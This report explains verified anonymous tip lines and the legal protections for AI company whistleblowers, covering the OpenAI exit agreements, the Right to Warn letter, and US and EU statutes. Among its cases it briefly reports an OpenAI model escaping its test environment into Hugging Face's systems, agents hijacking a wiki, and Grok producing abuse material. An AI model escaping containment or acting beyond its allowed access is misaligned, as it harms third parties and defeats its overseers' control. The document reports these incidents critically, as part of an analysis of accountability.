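# Anonymous verified tip lines and legal protections for AI whistleblowers

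## What a verified anonymous tip line is and why AI staff would use one

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at their organisation. A tip line is a standing channel for receiving such reports, and a company, a government or a nonprofit may run one. If the whistleblower gives a name, the recipient can check that the report comes from someone who worked there, but the whistleblower has to trust the recipient to keep the name secret. Without any check, the report could have come from a competitor or from someone who has only read the news. A verified anonymous tip line is meant to avoid both problems by confirming that the sender works at a particular company without revealing anything else about who the sender is.

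A verified tip comes from someone who has shown that they are an insider. Insiders can misread a test result or hold a grudge, so somebody still has to check whether the tip is true.

### Who receives a report, and who knows the name

Internal reporting goes to people within the organisation, such as a manager, an ethics office, a company hotline or the board. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for example, asks staff to take safety or compliance concerns to listed channels and promises to protect those who do so in good faith from retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, blacklisting or other punishment for a report. Official reporting goes to a regulator, the police or a legislature, and public reporting goes to the press or directly to readers online.

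One person may use all of these. Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, first complained inside the company that its image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures, then took the matter to the Federal Trade Commission, the Senate and the public. Jones still works at Microsoft, according to *Case Studies*, a collection by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps people inside AI companies who are thinking of speaking up. The law forbids punishing workers for certain reports, called protected disclosures. Whether a report qualifies depends on its subject, the worker's reasonable belief and who receives it, so a worker may be protected when telling a regulator something but not when telling a journalist the same thing.

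Some whistleblowers want no secrecy. In September 2026 a researcher who had just quit Anthropic said openly that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Others want anonymity or confidentiality, which people often confuse. The recipient of a tip does not know who an anonymous tipster is, but knows who a confidential tipster is and promises not to tell.

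The person who made that promise can be forced to break it. *Selfhood in the Shadows*, from the Applied Social Media Lab, explains that journalists must learn enough about a source to trust the story, but may then face a subpoena that forces them to reveal what they learned. If the recipient of a tip never learns the source's name, a subpoena cannot force them to reveal it.

Anonymity also comes in degrees. A tip's anonymity set is the group of people who could have sent it. If the tip mentions only what the whole company heard at a staff meeting, the set may include thousands of people. Quoting a memo that went to six people reduces it to six, however carefully the sender hid their name. Proof of employment also narrows the set, from anyone to the staff of one company, which a tipster accepts in order to be believed.

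### The parts of a double-blind line

Here, "double-blind" means that whoever checks employment never sees the tip, and whoever reads the tip never learns the sender's name. The term comes from experiments in which neither the subjects nor the researchers know who received the treatment. It has no settled meaning for tip lines, and could be stretched to cover any line on which sender and recipient stay strangers. A record linking a name to a tip could ruin a whistleblower. If separate parties hold the names and the tips, a hacker or a court has to get both sets of records and still needs something, such as timestamps, to match them.

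A verified anonymous tip line has five parts. The first is verification, in which the tipster proves employment, perhaps by showing control of a company email address, and receives a token that confirms they are on staff without naming them. The second is sending the tip, which must leave no trace in the company's network or in the file itself. The third is matching, in which the line can hold a tip under seal until a second one about the same matter arrives, so that no one has to come forward alone. This arrangement is known as information escrow. The fourth is assessment by someone with the technical knowledge to judge whether the tip is true and how serious it is. The fifth is legal protection, which limits what the company can do to the tipster if the other four parts fail.

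Mark MacGann, who gave reporters the more than 100,000 records behind the Uber Files, carried hard drives and paper in suitcases. He thought companies' surveillance of their staff had made this impossible to repeat, according to a report on a webinar with him by GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists. The technical needs he listed were delivery, matching and the verification of leaks. The nonprofit Psst already matches technology workers who have similar concerns. Its reasoning, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, is that people who speak as a group are harder to identify.

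### What only staff can see

A verified tip line is useful because outsiders often cannot find out the same facts about AI companies by other means. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, observes that most of what the world knows about developers' practices is what the developers chose to disclose. It cites a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers on openness. The average was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what the companies do to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. The report also notes that outsiders cannot tell whether leading developers have basic protections, such as access controls, around their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want to copy). The scores predate SB 53, the California transparency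 law of September 2025, and may have improved since.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) give the example of a company that trains a model that outperforms its rivals. A routine internal test shows that, with a little coaxing, the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, and publicly misstates the test results. Only the people who ran the test or read its results know what it found. Bullock and Arnold add that the company's conduct might not be clearly illegal, which is one reason an employee in this position would hesitate to report it.

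In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) complain in the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI disclosed the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the company reportedly knew of this for months and kept it quiet until independent researchers found out, while Koch, Turner and Scorah put the delay at weeks.

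However, outsiders uncovered these cases without a tip line, because the agents had trespassed on somebody else's computers and the victims had logs. Outsiders have no such records of a bad test result, or of a decision to ship a model on schedule despite one. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an OpenAI employee who had spotted the danger before the Hugging Face break-in. Only an insider could have given that warning.

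### The OpenAI exit agreements

Insiders may know a great deal and still have strong reasons to keep quiet. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, citing a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The case that made the subject famous came two years earlier and concerned money that staff had already earned.

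Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting. In April 2024 he announced his resignation on LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers read, and on 11 May he confirmed there that he had refused to sign the company's exit agreement. His refusal put at risk his vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights he had finished earning, which he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

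On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. Piper wrote, in a passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that the agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed broke it. It combined a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids a worker to share the company's confidential information, with a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company, even if it rests entirely on public facts. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes some of the wording, which required the employee to avoid disparaging statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A researcher who used OpenAI's own published papers to explain why they thought the company reckless could have broken that term.

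OpenAI reversed its position within a week. The day after the Vox article, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that documents Vox then obtained bore the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. In a statement carried by NBC Los Angeles (2024), it also promised to drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering most past employees.

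Altman's claim that the company never took the equity may well be true, but it matters less than it sounds. AIWI finds that the threat of losing equity had been common in OpenAI's departure terms since 2017, and the public learned of it only in 2024. AIWI quotes an estimate from a LessWrong post that more than 500 people may have signed, but it could find only five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them. OpenAI's retreat also didn't free Kokotajlo to say everything. He pointed out that he was still under the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, and such terms have some force under ordinary contract law.

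### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, then helped organise an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared on 4 June 2024. Eleven current or former OpenAI staff signed it, as did Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda from Google DeepMind. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

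The letter's signatures also show the problem. Seven people gave their names, and only one of them, Nanda, was a current employee. The four current OpenAI employees who signed all did so as "Anonymous", as did two former ones. Readers cannot check that those six worked at OpenAI and have to rely on the named signatories, who in effect vouched for them.

The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements left them free to raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law concentrates on illegal acts when many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

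1. to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits;
2. to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former staff could take risk-related concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public so long as trade secrets stay protected;
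4. not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The second and fourth requests together offer companies a bargain. The signatories hold that staff should be free to go public until an adequate anonymous process exists, but accept that staff should try that process first once it does.

They did not specify how the process should work. In their phrase, "verifiably" modifies "anonymous", meaning that staff should be able to confirm for themselves that the process hides their identity. A double-blind line must also show the recipient that the sender is an employee, which is a rather different technical requirement.

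OpenAI's spokesperson replied that staff could raise concerns anonymously through its round-the-clock Integrity Line. That is a company line, and the signatories had also asked for a route to regulators and an independent body. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to publish whistleblowing policies, later said that some companies' internal systems might be working relatively well, but that neither the campaigners nor the insiders they had spoken to knew whether they were.

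### Sixteen anonymous disclosures

Many insiders have gone to journalists. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* tracks 30 selected cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026, and classes 16 of them as related to AI safety. The cases come from a broader search for whistleblowing at leading AI and technology companies, which found more than 70 cases. AIWI has so far published 22 of these, including the 16 related to AI safety and six with named whistleblowers. It worked from public material such as news articles and congressional records, and did not ask the companies to corroborate any of it.

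Some of the sixteen cases involve things an outsider could not have seen. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and that it had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. More than 30 current and former workers at xAI described users asking its chatbot, Grok, for child sexual abuse material, which it sometimes produced. A Meta employee disclosed a 200-page internal document that allowed chatbots to engage children in "sensual" conversation. Other cases concern military use, including the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A few have little to do with safety in the ordinary sense, such as the slow start of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture.

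Meta confirmed that its document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. This is good evidence that such disclosures can change a company's conduct. AIWI also lists the French police raid on xAI's offices as an outcome. The raid came days after one of the stories, but timing alone does not show that the story caused it.

The count is a weak measure of how many AI staff blow the whistle. It covers news stories that AIWI selected, and a single story may have one source or dozens. Some sources never worked at an AI company. The account of xAI's Pentagon contract came from a former Pentagon official, and federal employees were among the sources for a story about the government using Grok to monitor staff. AIWI's tallies are also slightly inconsistent. Its summary attributes six cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list contains seven for OpenAI, six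 for xAI, two for Meta and one for Anthropic. AIWI also says that a year of anonymous disclosures outpaced nearly a decade of named ones, but it selected both sets of cases from a larger number, so the ratio may reflect what it chose to write up. The count also excludes people who kept silent or sent a tip that no journalist published.

Another difficulty with citing the sixteen as evidence of demand for a verified anonymous line is that most of them were probably confidential sources rather than truly anonymous ones. When a newspaper quotes an anonymous source, the reporter usually knows the person's name, and AIWI does not separate these sources from any whose names the reporter didn't know. These people were willing to trust a reporter, but the cases don't show whether they, or the colleagues who stayed quiet, would trust a technical system instead.

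Even if a source can trust a reporter, the employer may identify the source through its own search. In one of the sixteen stories, published in February 2026, *The Information* reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's security team had built a custom version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. The team gave it news articles and access to the company's Slack messages, email and documents. It compared the articles with internal communications to work out which employees had had access to the leaked information.

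## Which conduct an engineer can lawfully report

An employer that identifies who sent a tip, as OpenAI's security team was trying to do, may have no right to punish that person. That depends first on what the tip was about. Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Most whistleblower statutes forbid dismissal only for reports of lawbreaking, and much of what AI staff fear is legal.

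LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives an example similar to Bullock and Arnold's, in which a company releases a model that, according to the company's own tests, can very effectively help someone make bioweapons. California's general whistleblower statute would not protect an employee who took the test results to the government unless the release broke a law.

### The tests side by side

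That statute is Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code (2024), which LawAI considers the most important existing protection for staff at leading AI companies, because most of those companies are headquartered in the state. The California Legislature added a narrower law for AI developers, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York Labor Law's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* and Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited* protect some warnings about legal conduct. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still a bill, would do so nationally for AI. A federal statute, 10 U.S.C. 4701, already covers defence contractors' staff, and an EU directive covers workers who report breaches of EU law.

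| Law | What the report must concern | Must the conduct be illegal? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, Section 1102.5 | "violation of state or federal statute", or of a local, state or federal rule | Yes |
| SB 53 (California Legislature) | "specific and substantial danger" from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the state's AI transparency act | Not if the danger is catastrophic |
| New York Labor Law | a breach of law, or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" | No |
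| Illinois Compiled Statutes | a breach of law, or a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill (U.S. Senate) | a breach of federal law, or "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" | No |
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 | a breach of law or serious misconduct on a defence contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | No |
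| EU Whistleblower Directive | a breach of the EU AI Act or of certain other EU laws | Yes, though dodging the purpose of a law also counts |

The worker does not have to be right. California and New York require a reasonable belief, while Illinois requires a "good faith belief". The National Law Review suggested that the Illinois standard might be easier to meet, although Illinois courts had not yet defined it. Section 1102.5 protects an engineer who reasonably but wrongly thinks that a release breaks the law, but not a better-informed colleague who knows the release is legal and thinks it dangerous.

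SB 53 fills part of that gap. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of shares does not count as damage. The incident must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
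- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

LawAI's bioweapons case would now qualify if the expected harm were large enough. Its example of a model that coaches terrorists in using conventional explosives probably would not, however many people might die, because the final list still doesn't include them. LawAI was writing about a draft that set the threshold at 100 people, and the legislature later lowered that number.

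SB 53 protects staff who warn of dangers above the catastrophic threshold. It also protects staff who report a breach of its transparency rules, which ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues write that the law protects safety disclosures only above the threshold, but that is true only of warnings about danger. Bullock and Arnold imagined a company that misstates its tests of a model that can carry out crippling cyberattacks. A California employee of such a company could now report the misstatement as a breach of law.

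The danger tests in New York and Illinois apply to employers in general and set no minimum number of victims. Sayidali and colleagues mention only New York as an exception to the rule that states protect reports of illegality, but the Illinois text is at least as broad. Neither statute is likely to help someone who lives and works in San Francisco. The federal bill would help them. Its danger test extends to national security, and it would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

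In Europe the question is mostly whether the conduct breaks the AI Act. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for potential whistleblowers, give the example of an employee reporting that a powerful general-purpose model lacks the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires. The Whistleblower Directive did not automatically protect such a report before 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, but it might have if the matter also concerned product safety, consumer protection or privacy. The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 without changing that date, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* confirms that the act has applied generally since then.

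The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Companies cannot breach these duties until they apply, so staff have less to report in the meantime. Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether the directive covers risks from a model that a company uses only internally.

### A model fitted to an autonomous weapon

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in California finds colleagues adapting the company's model to guide a drone for the US military. The drone will select and attack targets without a human approving each strike.

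The Pentagon's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, does not ban them but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean approving every attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous designs before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for urgent military need. The laws of war also apply. The engineer's discovery alone is therefore not evidence of a breach. Faked test results, a missing review, or signs that the drone cannot tell soldiers from civilians would be much better evidence.

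Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over lawful uses of this kind for much of 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The terms prohibited using Anthropic's model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, says that in January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

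The Pentagon had used two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in San Francisco in August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Both cases were about whether the government could exclude a supplier, and did not settle what an employee may report. According to AIWI's account of the dispute, Anthropic's engineers raised concerns internally, but the company shared their position. An engineer at a company that had accepted "any lawful use" would be in a more difficult position, since the contract would permit the drone and Pentagon policy might too. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon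 to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Congress would be very interested in evidence that it was doing so, but the Pentagon would not commit an offence just by changing its intention.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the San Francisco judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product. This is a serious argument against letting companies veto missions, but a weaker one against protecting an engineer's report to an inspector general or a member of Congress, because reporting gives the engineer no power to stop anything.

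Most of the tests help the engineer little. Section 1102.5 requires a reasonable belief that the project breaks a law, which the engineer might have if, say, the company were exporting the weapon without a licence. SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A sale to a private militia would fall outside both exceptions, but the engineer would still need grounds to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

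For an engineer in New York or Illinois, the question would be whether a military drone endangers the public. It is unclear whether courts would count civilians in a foreign war zone as part of the public. Danger to the public would be easier to show if the drone misidentified people during tests near an American town. The federal bill's reference to national security might cover a weapon so unreliable that it put troops at risk, although the government could argue that national security is the reason for building it.

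Article 2 of the EU AI Act (2024) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a recital extends the exclusion to civilian systems later put to military use. The Whistleblower Directive has its own national security exclusion. An employee in Europe could still report that the civilian version of the same model breached the AI Act. Other cases will be less clear because, as a post on Verfassungsblog points out, national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security in practice.

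### Defence contractors and classified facts

The engineer's best protection is probably 10 U.S.C. 4701. This statute protects employees of Pentagon contractors and subcontractors who reasonably believe they have evidence of any of the following:

- gross mismanagement of a defence contract, or gross waste of the department's money;
- an abuse of authority relating to a contract;
- a breach of a law, rule or regulation related to a contract;
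- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Federal law therefore already protects staff at an AI company with a Pentagon contract when they report certain dangers, a protection Congress has not yet passed for most of the industry. Reporting that the company had skipped a review under Directive 3000.09 might also count as reporting a breach of a rule, especially if the contract required compliance with the directive. The statute covers reports to Congress, an inspector general, certain other officials and the people at the contractor who handle misconduct, but not reports to the press.

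It also does not protect a contractor's employee whose disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activities, or who learned the facts while working on a contract for such an agency. This exclusion could easily apply to an engineer who works on targeting. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, for example, is part of both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, and it took over much of Project Maven, the military's best-known programme for finding targets with AI. A separate statute, 50 U.S.C. 3234, forbids retaliation against intelligence contractors' staff, but only for reports to a short list of recipients such as inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees.

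If the facts are classified, whether the engineer commits a crime can depend on who receives them. Section 4701 does not create a new right to disclose classified information. An employee with a security clearance can take it to the Pentagon's inspector general, whose hotline accepts classified complaints over secure government networks. For intelligence matters, a 1998 law lets employees and contractors bring an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the agency head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.

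Sending classified information to a newspaper or a nonprofit's tip line may violate the Espionage Act, even if the information reveals a crime, and American courts have not accepted a public-interest defence. A double-blind tip line does not change this, because verifying the sender's employment does not give the person who reads the tip a security clearance. The operator should warn people about classified material before they start typing and direct them to an inspector general instead.

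### Fake personas that sway voters

In the second case, an engineer finds that the company runs hundreds of fake social media personas for a political client. The personas chat with voters, claim to be their neighbours and steer them towards a candidate.

By 2025 more than half of American states had a law on election deepfakes. Most of these laws deal with fabricated pictures, video or audio of real people, usually candidates, so they don't cover an invented person, such as a fake neighbour. They are also vulnerable in court. In August 2025 a federal judge in Sacramento struck down two that California had passed the year before. One required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, and the judge held that it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The other restricted the distribution of such content, and the judge found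 that it violated the First Amendment.

An older California law fits the engineer's case much better. Since July 2019, California has banned using an undisclosed bot to deceive a person in the state in order to influence their vote. A company that operates such accounts itself would probably break this law, and the engineer could report it under Section 1102.5. The argument is weaker if the company only sells the software, because the law bans using a bot and does not mention building one. The law also covers only accounts that are wholly or almost wholly automated, so it might not apply to a client whose staff wrote many of the posts.

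Other breaches depend on details the engineer may not know. Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money on American elections, so the client's identity matters. If the personas call people, robocall rules apply. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under those rules, and it later fined a consultant $6 million over calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary.

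Consumer-protection law applies less readily. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce", and persuading someone to vote is not ordinarily commerce. The FTC might be able to act if the company told paying customers that it never allowed political manipulation while selling it.

A stolen election might do more lasting harm than a faulty drone, but the danger tests mostly do not cover it. It does not fit SB 53's list, and it is hard to describe as a danger to public health or safety in New York or Illinois. The federal bill might cover a foreign operation as a danger to national security, but for a domestic campaign the engineer would have to show a breach of federal law.

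Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The act's recitals describe that harm mainly as damage to health or financial interests, so it is unclear whether a changed vote would count.

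Article 50 of the AI Act is an easier basis for a report in Europe. It requires providers to design their systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty still took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to meet a separate duty to mark synthetic content, and that date has also passed. The act classes systems intended to influence voting as high-risk, but the high-risk duties for them were postponed to December 2027. An employee in Europe could therefore report the personas' hidden identity without having to prove that they changed anyone's vote. If the personas spoke only to voters in Ohio, the act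 would probably not apply at all.

### How courts have read "danger"

Courts have often read "substantial and specific danger" narrowly, though a company's lawyer might object that the phrase is too vague and that any engineer who dislikes a release could call it dangerous. In *Remba v. Federation Employment & Guidance Service* (1990), New York's highest court ruled against a woman who said her employer had fired her for objecting to fraudulent billing of the city. In a 2011 decision, available on Leagle, a court found no such danger in an employer's alleged failure to check whether job applicants could legally work. KMM's *New York Appellate Courts Rule on "Whistleblower" Law* (1995) reports that a threat to one person's safety was not enough either.

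These cases predate a change in New York's statute. The earlier text, reprinted in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, required a breach of law that also created a danger. Either a breach or a danger is now enough, so a worker who reported fraudulent billing today could rely on the breach alone. But the legislature kept the words about danger, and courts will probably still read them as excluding purely financial harm.

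Federal courts have more experience with a similar test, which has long protected government employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, had told a newspaper that understaffing was making parks and parkways less safe. She won her job back in 2011. The same court had earlier ruled against a prison psychologist who complained about inadequate suicide-watch arrangements, because it found the danger too speculative.

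Chambers warned about matters such as traffic accidents, which supports Sayidali and colleagues' view that courts do not require a catastrophe. The court's three factors suggest that an engineer would have a strong case if they had test results showing that a model gives working instructions for a pathogen and knew that the release was next week. A researcher who expects some future model to escape human control cannot say when it will happen or how likely it is, so their case would be weak even if the harm they fear is far worse.

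The objection about vagueness has some force for new technology, because engineers and their lawyers have no past rulings on dangerous models to consult. But exact numbers do not remove the difficulty. An engineer who relies on SB 53 has to judge whether an accident that has never happened could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which is at least as hard as judging whether a danger is substantial.

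### When a company breaks its own promises

It is often easier to prove that a company broke a published commitment than that its AI is dangerous, because anyone can compare what the company published with what it did. SB 53 requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only staff whose jobs involve managing such risks, but other employees can report the violation under Section 1102.5 because breaking the framework violates state law.

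The company still writes the commitments in its framework and can change them. If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and from then on staff can hold it only to the new text. Penalties for breaking commitments also give companies a reason to commit to less. SB 53 limits this by listing the topics a framework must address, but it lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards.

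Promises made outside the framework have less legal weight. These normally include policies against election manipulation and contract terms like Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare. An employee who discovered that the company was secretly ignoring one of these would have to report it as deception of customers or investors. This can work, because the FTC has brought cases over broken public promises for decades, particularly about privacy, but it takes a creative legal argument. In the EU, the 2026 amendments describe the AI Act's codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", so an employee reporting a breach of a code would need to connect it to a duty in the act itself.

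Legislators have good reason to protect reports that a company has broken any specific, published safety promise. The employee would not need to estimate casualties or interpret election law, and the company would have chosen the standard itself. General slogans about responsible AI should not count, because nobody could say what would break them. Legislators could protect the report without fining the company for the broken promise, which would give companies less reason to stop making promises.

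## What a nondisclosure agreement can forbid

Most AI staff sign a nondisclosure agreement when they join, so an engineer who finds something reportable has usually promised not to tell anyone outside the company. The agreement typically covers everything the company treats as confidential, including test results, release plans and internal messages.

A tip line cannot release an engineer from a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). If the NDA validly forbids sending a test report to a nonprofit, sending it anonymously is still a breach, though the company will have more trouble identifying whom to sue. Whether a disclosure is lawful depends on its content and its recipient. Pointing out that a product contradicts the company's published policy reveals nothing confidential, so it does not breach the agreement. To reveal a secret lawfully, the engineer needs a law that overrides the contract for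 that subject and that recipient.

Several such laws exist, but staff don't always know about them. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI employee who knew of no government channel and believed that using one "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed". That belief was probably wrong for a report of lawbreaking. The quotation comes from an anonymous survey whose full results were still unpublished, so it doesn't show how common the belief is.

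A contract term can also keep people quiet even if no court would enforce it. In November 2026, staff at Google DeepMind were petitioning to remove a non-disparagement term that applies after they leave. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which relays a *Washington Post* story, Google said it did not plan to enforce the term against former staff. It had begun dropping the term from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people," one employee said. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori with helping to force a reversal on gagging former staff. If the old contracts are still in force, people who signed them can rely only on Google's statement that it does not plan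 to enforce the term.

### Laws that override the contract

American courts refuse to enforce a contract term when a strong public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. An agreement to hide a crime from the police is the standard example. LawAI notes that courts sometimes apply this rule to NDAs that would silence whistleblowers. But US law generally lets adults sign away their rights, and an engineer can't know how a court will rule.

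How much the engineer takes also matters. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), a former employee copied almost 11 gigabytes of company files as evidence for a fraud case. The federal appeals court that covers California saw some merit in a public-policy exception for whistleblowers, but held that it would not excuse copying on that scale. The company won its claim for breach of contract. An engineer who takes one relevant test report is in a much better position than one who downloads a whole folder and sorts through it later.

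Trade-secret law applies whether or not the engineer signed anything. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. Disclosing one wrongfully can lead to a lawsuit or a criminal charge. Since 2016, a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), has given whistleblowers immunity under these laws if they meet three conditions:

- They make the disclosure in confidence.
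- They make it to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney.
- They make it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

The immunity also covers documents that a person files under seal in a lawsuit. Employers have to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they cannot claim extra damages and legal fees from the employee under the federal trade-secret statute. Many engineers will therefore find a paragraph about it in their contracts.

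The third condition excludes disclosures about a danger that breaks no law. The statute gives immunity only from trade-secret claims and does not mention breach of contract, so a company could still sue over the NDA, and the engineer would have to argue that enforcing it violates public policy. The statute also does not excuse breaking into files. The employee may have to prove that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance manager said he had taken company documents only to give them to his lawyer. The court refused to dismiss the company's claim at the outset because it did not yet know what he had taken or what he meant to do with it.

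California's main whistleblower statute, Section 1102.5, has a related weakness. It bars employers from adopting rules that stop staff from reporting suspected lawbreaking to the government, but it doesn't apply to rules that protect trade secrets or to action against employees who break those rules. An engineer whose report of a crime includes a trade secret would also need the federal immunity.

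#### The SEC rule and the OpenAI complaint

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. Threatening to enforce an NDA counts as impeding, and the wording of an NDA can count too. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that told witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss them without the legal department's approval. The SEC did not know of any employee whom the form had silenced. The rule also applies to private companies, and several leading AI developers have been private for most of their existence.

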